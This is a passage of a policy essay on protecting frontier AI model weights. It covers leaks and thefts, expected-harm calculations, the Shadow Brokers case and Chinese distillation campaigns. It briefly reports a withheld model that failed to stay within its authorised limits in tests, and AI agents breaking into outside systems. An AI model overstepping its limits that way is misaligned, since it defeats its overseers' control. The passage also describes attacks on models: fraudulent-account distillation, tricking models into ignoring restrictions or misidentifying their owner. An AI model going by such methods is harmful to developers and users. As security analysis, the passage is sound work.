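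Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protection to every environment where it deployed its models and had made no exceptions. He later pointed to a change of 14 May 2025 that removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. Anthropic activated the standard that same month. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the theft Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them.

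Habryka answered that everyone he had asked outside Anthropic took "insiders" to mean the company's own staff. He estimated that the broader meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

The wording supports Habryka. Anthropic's policy introduces the exception in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and few readers would guess that it might cover an executive at Google. But Karnofsky's emphasis on authorised access brings the two positions closer. If the exception covers only people whom Anthropic has allowed to use the weights, the company has still promised to stop a technician who has only physical access to the machine.

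Theft by any of the three companies seems unlikely. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year, and Karnofsky thought even that kind of plan implausible for the time being. An outside attacker who breaks into a cloud company's systems may be a bigger worry, because a developer's weights are only as safe as the least secure place that holds them.

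Confidential computing is a partial technical answer. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, so even the machine's owner cannot easily read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for regular use. If it works as hoped, Anthropic would have less need to trust the companies that own the machines.

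### Known leaks and thefts after LLaMA

People cite several public incidents since LLaMA as proof that AI companies are easy to steal from. The incidents differ in what the thief took.

In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that one of its models had leaked. The weights got out through a party to which Mistral had given early access. RAND counts at least one leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that was among the best at the time, citing news reports about LLaMA and Mistral. In both cases the developer had given the weights to someone outside the company. The Mistral leak is therefore another example of the risk of trusting recipients, and is weak evidence about whether a hacker could have broken in.

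In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems that held its models. An outsider could therefore get past some of OpenAI's defences, though the weights were perhaps better protected than the messages. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of the intrusion when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

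The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied confidential files from the company's network to a personal account from May 2022 to about May 2023. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that a jury found he had stolen more than 2,000 pages about the hardware and software used to train and run large models. The pages included designs for Google's AI chips and for the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The jury's findings did not concern model weights.

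Ding had meanwhile discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors quoted a document in which the company said it only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used Ding's Google badge to make him appear to be at the office.

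A San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison on the remaining counts, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range was zero to six months, but Chhabria thought that too lenient for such a brazen theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

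Ding's case shows that one employee at a company with an excellent reputation for security could copy secrets for about a year. It is less informative about the theft of weights, because documents are so much smaller. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up a few megabytes and could be sent out in seconds, even under a limit of 10 megabits a second. Restricting outgoing data therefore protects huge files well but does very little to protect design documents. RAND made a similar point when it explained that it had concentrated on weights because an engineer can carry a model's design out of the building in their head.

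None of these cases involved an outsider who broke in and took a frontier model's weights. The two leaks of weights came from people with permission to have them, and the two thefts from inside company systems were of other secrets, not weights.

### Why few known thefts prove little

On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that the theft of an advanced model could immediately wipe out America's lead in AI. Alper, the Reuters reporter who saw the letters, wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that there are few known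 cases of malicious actors stealing model weights. The companies did not immediately respond to her requests for comment.

Khanna's questions are useful because the companies know things the public does not. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to keep quiet, as OpenAI did about its stolen messages, and a company cannot report a theft it has not discovered. As a member of the minority party, Khanna can ask for the information but cannot by himself compel the companies to provide it.

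The lack of known cases is better evidence against some kinds of theft than others. A thief who publishes the weights or demands a ransom makes the theft known, while an intelligence service has strong reasons to hide it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check that claim, but it would be surprising if most such attacks had become public.

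Suppose that someone starts out thinking it an even bet that a state has already stolen a frontier model's weights. Suppose also that such a theft would have only a 10% chance of becoming public by now. After learning that no such theft is publicly known, the probability should fall only slightly, to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

Now make the same calculation for a thief who would publish the weights, with a 95% chance that the public would have heard:

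(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5%.

The starting figures are invented, but similar ones would give the same contrast. The lack of reported thefts is fairly good evidence that thieves have not been stealing and publishing frontier models, but it is little evidence about whether spies have stolen models and kept them secret.

OpenAI and Anthropic complain that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones. This is another small clue that the Chinese companies don't have stolen weights, because with a copy of the weights they would have less need to train on outputs. A Chinese intelligence service could still have stolen weights without sharing them with commercial firms.

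RAND's estimates of what each class of attacker can do also predate the AI systems of 2026. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their own AI agents broke into secure outside systems. A less skilled attacker with a capable model can therefore probably now manage some steps that once took a stronger team, and a developer has to guard against its own models too. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, but they have to protect every route to the weights, while a thief needs only one.

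## Whether a stolen model spreads like a released one

A developer loses control of a model whether it publishes the weights or somebody steals them, but the harm that follows depends on who then holds a copy. A leak onto the public internet comes close to an open release, but a theft by a state that keeps its copy to itself is different. People who thought theft made it futile to withhold weights assumed instead that a hostile state's copy would do nearly all the harm of a published one.

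### Four routes compared

| | Open release | Public leak | Theft by criminals | Theft by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New holders | Anyone who downloads the files | Anyone who finds a copy | The thieves and their buyers | One government, perhaps with allies |
| Computing power to run the model | Each user must find it | Each user must find it | Thieves can rent or hijack machines | The state has its own data centres |
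| Reason to keep the copy secret | None | None once it is public | Mixed: a buyer may pay for exclusivity, but a blackmailer threatens to publish | Usually strong |
| Safeguards | Holders can remove them | Holders can remove them | Holders can remove them | Holders can remove them |
| Chance of recall | None | Almost none | Small, if police act before a sale | Almost none |

The routes differ most in the number of new holders. Once LLaMA was on BitTorrent, nobody could count the people who had it. Kembery (2024) notes in a Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, that publishing weights makes it very hard to track who has a capability. A state that steals a model and keeps it secret adds one holder. The developer still has good reason to guard its own copies, because other governments and criminal groups don't have the weights. After a public leak, RAND observes,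 there is no longer any value in securing particular copies.

A copy of a model is useful only to someone who can run it. The smallest LLaMA was easy to run. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user who had loaded it into about 22 GB of graphics memory by 4 March 2023, the day after the torrent appeared, and a top gaming card of the time had 24 GB. Frontier models are much larger, and Anderljung and colleagues noted that people could seldom run them on consumer hardware and usually needed to rent advanced machines through the cloud. A 1-terabyte file like the one Jason Clinton guarded at Anthropic needs at least 13 chips. At the $1.50 an hour that an early LLaMA user paid for each chip, those would cost about $20 an hour, or $14,000 a month. Most hobbyists would not pay this, but an organised fraud ring could. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent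 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, $1,000 buys at least 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words. A thief would probably pay more per word than a company that keeps its machines busy all day, but could still get a lot of text for the money.

The difference between a public copy and a secret one is therefore smaller for large models, because fewer members of the public can use what they download. Some difference remains, since the people best able to rent a dozen chips include the criminals at issue in the licensing proposals. Renting does expose a criminal to the company that owns the machines. Kembery discusses a proposal to make large cloud providers check their customers' identities, much as banks do, but warns that decentralised markets for computing could let people stay anonymous. A state with its own data centres avoids this problem. It can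 also do more with the model, because running 1,000 copies at once would take about 13,000 chips, well beyond what a fraud ring could obtain.

A state usually has strong reasons to keep a stolen model secret. Banerjee gives several in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty post on thieves' motives. Publishing the weights would reveal that the state had robbed an American company, which would harm its diplomatic relations. The developer could prove it owned the model if it had trained the model to react in an unusual way to a secret phrase. The company would probably also tighten its security, so the state might not be able to steal from it again. Banerjee has no observed thefts to cite, but the reasoning fits what intelligence services normally do with stolen information.

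The same post raises the exception that a state might sell the weights to other governments, possibly for more than $100 million. Banerjee doubts they would sell for that much if open models were only a couple of months behind. A thief would also struggle to make money by selling public access, because the developer has more chips and lower costs. A commercial thief is therefore more likely to be a gang that sells the file itself. Each buyer could then resell it, though one who wants an advantage over others has some reason not to. Banerjee also considers hackers who would publish a stolen model because they believe all models should be open, which would immediately turn the theft into a public leak.

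Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, regardless of how they got the weights, as Banerjee also notes. The ability to remove safeguards therefore cannot explain why one way of getting the weights would be more dangerous than another.

Recalling the weights fails for different reasons depending on whether they were leaked, stolen by a gang or stolen by an intelligence service. After Meta complained about Shawn Presser's LLaMA repository, GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, made up of the original and other users' copies. Vice reported that Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, cautioned users against uploading the weights. Both companies cooperated, but the weights continued to spread by torrent. Police who catch a gang early might seize its only copy, but they could never be sure there were no others. If an intelligence service has the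 weights, no court can order it to delete them.

### What a leak lacks

A leaked model comes without its developer's help. The Mistral model that leaked in January 2024 appeared online under the name Miqu, with no reliable account of its origin. According to VentureBeat, some users guessed that Mistral was secretly leaking its own new product, until the company confirmed that the model was an old one. The leaked copy was also compressed and watermarked.

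Even so, users took up Miqu quickly. The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most of the community's first tests, and that on one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. These were informal tests by enthusiasts, but they suggest that a capable model can attract users without documentation. Users could not get a description of its training, a list of known faults, or a developer who would fix them.

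A leak also gives nobody the right to build a business on the model. A hospital or software company that used leaked weights in a product would risk a lawsuit and could hardly advertise where the product came from. A university might forbid its researchers to use the files. Fraudsters don't have these worries, so a leak discourages useful work with the model much more than it discourages misuse.

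A leak is, if anything, worse than an open release of the same model. Roughly the same criminals and governments get the weights, but the public loses some of the benefits that might have justified publishing them. If Meta had published LLaMA openly, security testers and small companies would have been better off, and criminals probably wouldn't have gained much more.

### The Shadow Brokers

No public case shows what happens after a state steals a frontier model. In the closest well-documented comparison, a foreign espionage group and the general public both came to use hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

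In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that it attributed to the Equation Group, highly skilled hackers whom security researchers link to the NSA. It released samples and offered the rest to the highest bidder. It published more over the following months, and on 14 April 2017 it released a large final batch that included EternalBlue, a program that exploits a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over a computer.

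WannaCry began to spread 28 days later, on 12 May. It locked the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom, and it used EternalBlue to move between machines. *Security Advisory 2017-012* (2017), from CERT-EU, the team that protects the computers of EU institutions, reported more than 200,000 affected machines. The count later passed 300,000, in 150 countries, according to *WannaCry (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia. The victims included Britain's National Health Service, the carmaker Renault and the Russian interior ministry. WannaCry and NotPetya, another attack that used the published tools, together caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

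Two years later the security company Symantec found that someone else had been using related tools before the April 2017 release. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a hacking group of that name, which others link to China. On 31 March 2016 Buckeye used a version of DoublePulsar, one of the Equation Group's tools, against a target in Hong Kong, and an hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. In September it attacked an educational institution in Hong Kong. These are the only three attacks that Symantec dates to before the release. They were apparently meant to steal information over a long period without anyone noticing.

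An espionage group had a powerful tool for at least a year and, as far as anyone knows, used it on a handful of chosen targets. A similar tool disrupted hospitals and factories around the world within a month of being published. This contrast is the best available support for treating a secret copy differently from a public one.

The evidence has some gaps. Symantec could count only the attacks it found, and spies try to avoid detection. Buckeye's tools also overlapped with the published ones but were not identical. For example, WannaCry used EternalBlue, which Symantec did not report Buckeye using. It is also unclear whether Buckeye stole anything. Symantec thinks the group may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic it recorded during an Equation Group attack, and considers it less likely that the tool came from a poorly secured server or a rogue insider.

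The case also casts doubt on the idea that states keep stolen material to themselves. France's Gendarmerie nationale describes the Shadow Brokers as a group with alleged links to Russian intelligence. If the allegation is true, a state helped to publish another state's secrets, presumably because it valued embarrassing or damaging the United States more than using the tools privately. Publishing under an invented name would also have let it avoid some of the diplomatic consequences. A government with its own advanced models might similarly publish a stolen one to ruin an American company's business.

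Secret copies can also leak without anyone planning it. The NSA had strong reasons to keep its tools private, and more experience of doing so than almost any other organisation, yet it lost them. A foreign agency that steals a model could lose it in the same way. Symantec also found that somebody kept using Buckeye's tools until September 2018, after the group seemed to have disappeared. Buckeye may have passed them to another group, or it may have just kept operating in secret.

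The United States, Britain and three of their allies blamed North Korea for WannaCry. If they are right, the most destructive user of EternalBlue in those first weeks was a state that apparently got the tool from the public release. States differ a great deal in what they can steal, while the futility argument is about adversaries who can steal whatever they like. China might be able to steal a well-guarded model that North Korea could not, but publishing the model would give it to both.

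### Where the comparison fails

EternalBlue was a small program that ran on an ordinary computer. Once it was published, anyone with "a modicum of technical expertise" could use it, as the Gendarmerie nationale put it. WannaCry then spread by itself, using infected machines to find more victims. A stolen frontier model needs at least a dozen expensive chips to run, so it cannot run on an ordinary office computer. Fewer people could therefore use a published model than could use EternalBlue, and the 28 days between EternalBlue's release and WannaCry don't indicate how fast a model would cause harm.

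However, a stolen model may remain dangerous for longer than an exploit like EternalBlue. Microsoft could write an update that made EternalBlue useless against any computer that installed it. No update can remove a stolen model's abilities, although people can strengthen whatever it might be used to attack. Kembery warns against assuming that a copy becomes harmless once newer models overtake it, because people can give an old model tools and further training.

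A state can also keep a model secret more easily than an exploit. Each time a spy uses an exploit, it runs on the victim's machine or crosses the victim's network, where someone may record and copy it, as Buckeye perhaps did. A state can run a stolen model inside its own buildings, so its enemies may see the results, such as a convincing fake message, without getting access to the weights. In this respect, a state's stolen model would probably reach other people less readily than the Shadow Brokers case suggests.

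### A sum for the futility argument

A rough calculation shows how much of the futility argument depends on the state's copy. All its numbers are invented.

Score the total harm from openly releasing a dangerous model as 100. If only a hostile state gets a copy, the harm is 40. If the model stays secure, it is 5, from people who misuse the developer's own service. Now suppose the developer withholds the weights. There is a 50% chance that a state steals them and keeps them, a 10% chance that they leak to the public, which is as bad as releasing them, and a 40% chance that they stay secure. The expected harm from withholding is

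0.5 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 5 = 32.

Theft will more likely than not put a copy of the model in the hands of a hostile state or the whole world, but withholding the weights still avoids about two-thirds of the harm of releasing them.

Someone who fears hostile states above all might say that a state's copy does harm of 95. The result is then

0.5 × 95 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 5 = 59.5.

If that person also thinks state theft is 90% likely, with a leak in the remaining 10% of cases, it becomes

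0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 100 = 95.5.

Withholding the model now gains almost nothing, but a high chance of theft does not produce this result on its own. If theft is 90% likely and the state's copy does harm of only 40, the expected harm is 46.

| Expected harm from withholding (open release = 100) | State theft 50%, leak 10% | State theft 90%, leak 10% |
|---|---|---|
| State's copy does harm of 40 | 32 | 46 |
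| State's copy does harm of 95 | 59.5 | 95.5 |

Zuckerberg and Andreessen focused mostly on how likely theft is, but in this example what the thief does afterwards matters more. If the state's copy does 40 points of harm, raising the chance of state theft from 50% to 90% adds 14 points. With the chance of theft still at 50%, an increase in the copy's harm from 40 to 95 adds 27.5 points.

The state might of course lose its copy, as the NSA lost its tools. Suppose that one in five state copies later becomes public. The average harm from a state theft rises from 40 to

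0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52,

and the first total rises from 32 to 38. Onward spread makes withholding somewhat less effective, but it would have to be common to make withholding pointless.

These calculations leave out the benefits of publishing. Suppose release would bring benefits worth 30 on the same scale, beyond what people could get by using the model through an API. The net harm of release is then 100 − 30 = 70. Withholding still does less harm in three of the four cases in the table. In the last case it does much more, 95.5 against 70, so a developer who believes those numbers should publish.

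The developer could also improve its security. If better defences cut the chance of state theft from 90% to 50%, expected harm falls from 95.5 to 59.5, and withholding is again better than release as long as the extra security costs less than 10.5 points. People who think a state's copy would be almost as bad as a public one therefore have the most to gain from better security, unless no affordable defence would make much difference.

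### What delay buys

In the sums, a theft on the day a model finishes training also counts the same as one two years later. The WannaCry attack shows why the timing matters. The NSA learned of the theft and warned Microsoft, according to a Washington Post report relayed in International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and 59 days before the attack. If EternalBlue had come out with no warning, Microsoft would have had at most 28 days to find the flaw, write the fix and get people to install it.

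Many organisations had not installed the update by 12 May, and some were still running old versions of Windows for which no fix was yet available. Computers with the update were protected, so the delay helped only the organisations that had used it to install the update. This benefit also depended on the NSA knowing about the theft and telling someone who could respond, and a developer that never notices a break-in cannot warn anybody.

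To add delay to the example, suppose that the harm from a published model would build up evenly over five years, at 20 points a year. A state's copy does 19 points a year, and a secure model does 1. If a state is certain to steal the weights on the first day, withholding saves only 5 points out of 100. If the theft is just as certain but takes a year, the harm from withholding is

1 + 4 × 19 = 77,

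which saves 23. If defenders also use that year to halve whatever harm the state's copy could do, the total falls to

1 + 4 × 9.5 = 39.

Withholding a model can therefore bring a large benefit even if the model is certain to be stolen, provided the thief is slow and defenders use the time to prepare. The right preparations depend on the danger. If the model finds flaws in software, the developer could let the owners of important systems use it first, so that they can fix their flaws before anyone else looks for them.

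Seger and colleagues give a related reason to wait. They think a model that is too risky to publish today may become safe to publish later, as society gets better at coping with AI and developers find better safety methods. Keeping the choice open has some value in itself when nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

Delaying publication also delays its benefits, including any help that outside researchers would have given the defence. If a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, most of the gain from the delay disappears.

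The release decision makes little difference only if a state is nearly certain to steal the weights, does so soon, and does almost as much harm with them as publication would. Someone who mainly fears terrorists or fraudsters will reject the third condition, because a copy that a foreign government keeps secret does not help them, and so has good reason to want the weights withheld even if theft is very likely. But someone who mainly fears a rival government may well accept it. Banerjee's example is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, which a lagging country could steal and use in private to catch up. Publishing such a model would add less to the danger, and the case for withholding it depends on whether the developer can stop the rival or at least slow it down.

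## Copying a model's abilities without its weights

Guarding a model's weights achieves less if other developers can soon build a model with the same abilities. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described a wait of one to two years before others could do so. That wait has since fallen to months, and the US government has accused Chinese companies of shortening it by training on American models' answers.

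### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July that two leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, the only tasks it compared them on. Epoch had earlier estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited that estimate to a House committee in April.

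One of these figures compares open models with closed ones, while the other averages the gap between two countries over several years, so they do not show that the gap narrowed from seven months to four. A follower can also match the leader's test scores and still do worse at untested work. But all of these estimates are well below the one to two years in the 2023 paper.

### How distillation works

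A developer can catch up through its own research, or it can train on the answers of the model it wants to match, which engineers call distillation. Stanford's Alpaca was a small, cheap example. A company that wanted another model's programming ability would:

1. collect or generate a large number of programming problems;
2. send each one to the stronger model (the teacher) and save the answer, along with any reasoning the teacher shows;
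3. run the answers and discard the ones that don't work;
4. train its own model (the student) to produce the answers that remain.

In the last step, the training software looks up the probability *p* that the student gave to each word the teacher wrote, and adds −ln *p* to a total called the loss. It then adjusts the student's weights to make the loss smaller. If the student gave a word a probability of 0.2, that word adds about 1.6 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the word adds only about 0.2. After training on enough answers, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, though the student's developer has never seen the teacher's weights.

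Much distillation is routine. Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to give customers something faster and cheaper, and that academics distil companies' models for research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). A company that distils its own model can also train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word, whereas an outsider usually sees only the word the teacher chose. Someone who had stolen the weights could use those probabilities too.

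| | Distillation | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | When the model begins answering outsiders | When the developer saves the first useful checkpoint |
| What the copier gets | A different model with similar abilities on the tasks it asked about | An exact copy |
| What the copier misses | Abilities it didn't ask about, blocked answers and hidden reasoning | The developer's training data, methods and later updates |
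| What else it needs | A model to train, with the chips and staff to train it | Chips to run the file |
| Who might notice | The developer, cloud companies and resellers, from patterns of use | The developer, from signs of a break-in |
| Safeguards | Identity checks, limits on accounts, altered answers | Two-party control, isolated networks, limits on outgoing data |

Safeguards against stealing a model's weights hardly overlap with safeguards against copying its abilities. A developer could meet every security condition proposed in 2023 and still have its model's abilities copied through distillation, because the copier uses only the outputs that the company sends to its customers.

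Anthropic argues that models built through large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's guardrails, according to Fox News. This is plausible, because a company collecting programming answers has little reason to collect refusals. The same company would have trouble directly copying a dangerous ability, such as explaining how to make a pathogen, if the original model refuses to answer questions about it. General skills are harder to withhold. A model that learns to write and repair software also learns much of what it needs to attack software. The Frontier Model Forum told lawmakers in *The AI Security Landscape* that adversarial distillation adds to the cyber risk from advanced models.

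### Anthropic's letter about Alibaba

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI laboratory of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called this "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" in the letter, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The campaign allegedly ran from 22 April to 5 June and focused on software engineering, agentic reasoning and long tasks. Anthropic also claimed the campaign was meant to help Qwen acquire the advanced abilities of a frontier model called Mythos Preview, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*.

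Spread over the accounts, the total is less conspicuous than it sounds:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 = 1,152 exchanges per account, or about 26 a day for 45 days.

A busy programmer might use Claude that much. If most of the accounts were close to the average, Anthropic could not have found the campaign by looking for unusually heavy users, and would have had to notice that thousands of accounts were behaving alike. Yet their combined total is about 550 times the number of examples Stanford used for Alpaca.

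Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House's Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo in April. The memo accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and of tricking models into ignoring their restrictions.

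Only Anthropic has the full records of its traffic, so outsiders can't easily check its counts. It also has an interest in the outcome. In the letter, it asked Congress to penalise the Chinese laboratories responsible and to close loopholes that give them access to advanced American chips.

### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the accusation official and extended it to six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies allege that these firms have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of the companies'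 development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the data.

According to the agencies, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They send requests through "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that hide a customer's location, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. They also check the answers for signs that the provider has tampered with them. The agencies accuse MiniMax of trying to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

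The claim most relevant to speed is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 by the end of July. If the claim is right, Moonshot turned a new American model's answers into part of a rival product in about seven weeks at most. That is fast but possible, since a developer can add this kind of data late in training.

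Some details are reason for caution. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates as written cannot be right. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so Moonshot needed no false account to use it.

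The volume of copying is much better evidence of how hard the Chinese companies tried than of how much they gained. Measuring how much Claude's answers improved Kimi K3 would require training it again without them and comparing the two versions. The advisory is a serious accusation by three agencies with access to information the public doesn't have, but it does not establish how much of the companies' progress came from distillation.

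### The replies

None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment, Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI. China's Commerce Ministry said they had no basis in fact or law, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and accused the United States of double standards because American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*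 (2026) reported.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. American companies can also be accused of inconsistency, since music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. But defending distillation in general does not rebut the charge that the accused companies used fraudulent accounts and hid their location. And distilling a Chinese model whose weights are free to download is different from getting around a ban on access.

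### Stopping copiers without driving away customers

The agencies recommend looking for accounts that run day and night without the pauses a person would take, new subscriptions that reach their maximum use immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a provider that suspects distillation can show less of the model's reasoning or vary the model's explanations of correct answers. The provider can also quietly send the customer to a weaker model.

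False alarms would make providers reluctant to do much to an account on suspicion alone. As an invented example, suppose a provider has 10 million honest customers and 25,000 fraudulent accounts, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers. The detector would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 100,000 honest customers. If the provider gave everyone it flagged worse answers, more than four in five of those affected would be honest.

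Sharing information between companies would help, because someone blocked by one company for copying its models can move to another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share some of what they find, though Anthropic thinks antitrust rules make this harder than it should be. New leaks can also undo some of the defences. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October, security researchers at Xint described a flaw that let them move OpenAI models' hidden reasoning from one model to another, which might make distillation cheaper.

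### What a four-month lead is worth

The short lag strengthens the case against strict security. If anyone can download a similar model four months later, a theft gives criminals only four months' extra use of those abilities. SL5, RAND's strongest level of protection, is expensive for such a short lead. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted in 2023 that licensing would gain a few years at most, and on these figures even that looks too optimistic.

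The four-month figure comes from a period when, as far as anyone knows, companies mostly kept their best weights to themselves. If competitors could take the weights, the lag might be close to zero. A developer that secures each new model renews its lead, so outsiders stay months behind for as long as it keeps improving. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. A company that only copied probably couldn't overtake the developer it copied from, but a company can distil a model and then improve the result with its own research.

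How much a thief gains also depends on when the theft happens. For example, a company might finish training a model on 1 January and offer it through an API on 1 April, and an open model might match it on 1 August. Someone who stole the weights on 1 July would be only one month ahead of the public, while someone who stole them on 1 January would be seven months ahead, and for the first three of those months even paying customers would have nothing comparable. Distillation could not begin until the API opened on 1 April. The weights are therefore most worth protecting before release.

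### Models that outsiders cannot query

Companies withheld or restricted several advanced models in 2026. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Nobody outside the company can distil a model that only its staff can use. Outsiders would have to steal its weights or develop an equally capable model, so the security of the weights is the main barrier to their obtaining that model.

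Restricting a public model makes only some of its abilities harder to copy. OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public in September, but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A distiller with an ordinary account can copy much of the model's general skill but has to get past the refusals to copy the most dangerous part. A thief with the weights can remove the refusals. Distillation could also happen through any tester with full access, though a small group is much easier to watch than millions of customers.

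A developer can also release a withheld model's abilities indirectly. If OpenAI trained a cheaper model on the answers of one it considered too dangerous to release, the cheaper model might acquire some of the dangerous abilities. Once the cheaper model was available through an API, anyone could try to distil those abilities again. To contain the original's abilities, a developer would have to test models trained on its answers as carefully as the original.

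Even perfect security restricts access to a model's abilities only until another developer trains an equally capable model. The four-month lag is a poor estimate of how long that would take for a withheld model, because rivals could query, study and copy from the models they were catching up with.

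## Whether law can require and check weight security

None of the main American and European measures since 2023 requires a developer to get a licence before training or deploying a frontier model, but several require developers to protect their weights, or at least to publish how they do it. Most of these duties let each company decide how much protection is enough, and regulators have few ways to check.

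### American law after 2023

Biden's executive order imposed the only general federal duty on developers to report how they protected their weights, but it did not license them. That duty ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

A week earlier, the outgoing Biden administration had issued an export control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to send such weights to most countries. The licence requirement would have applied only to exports. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

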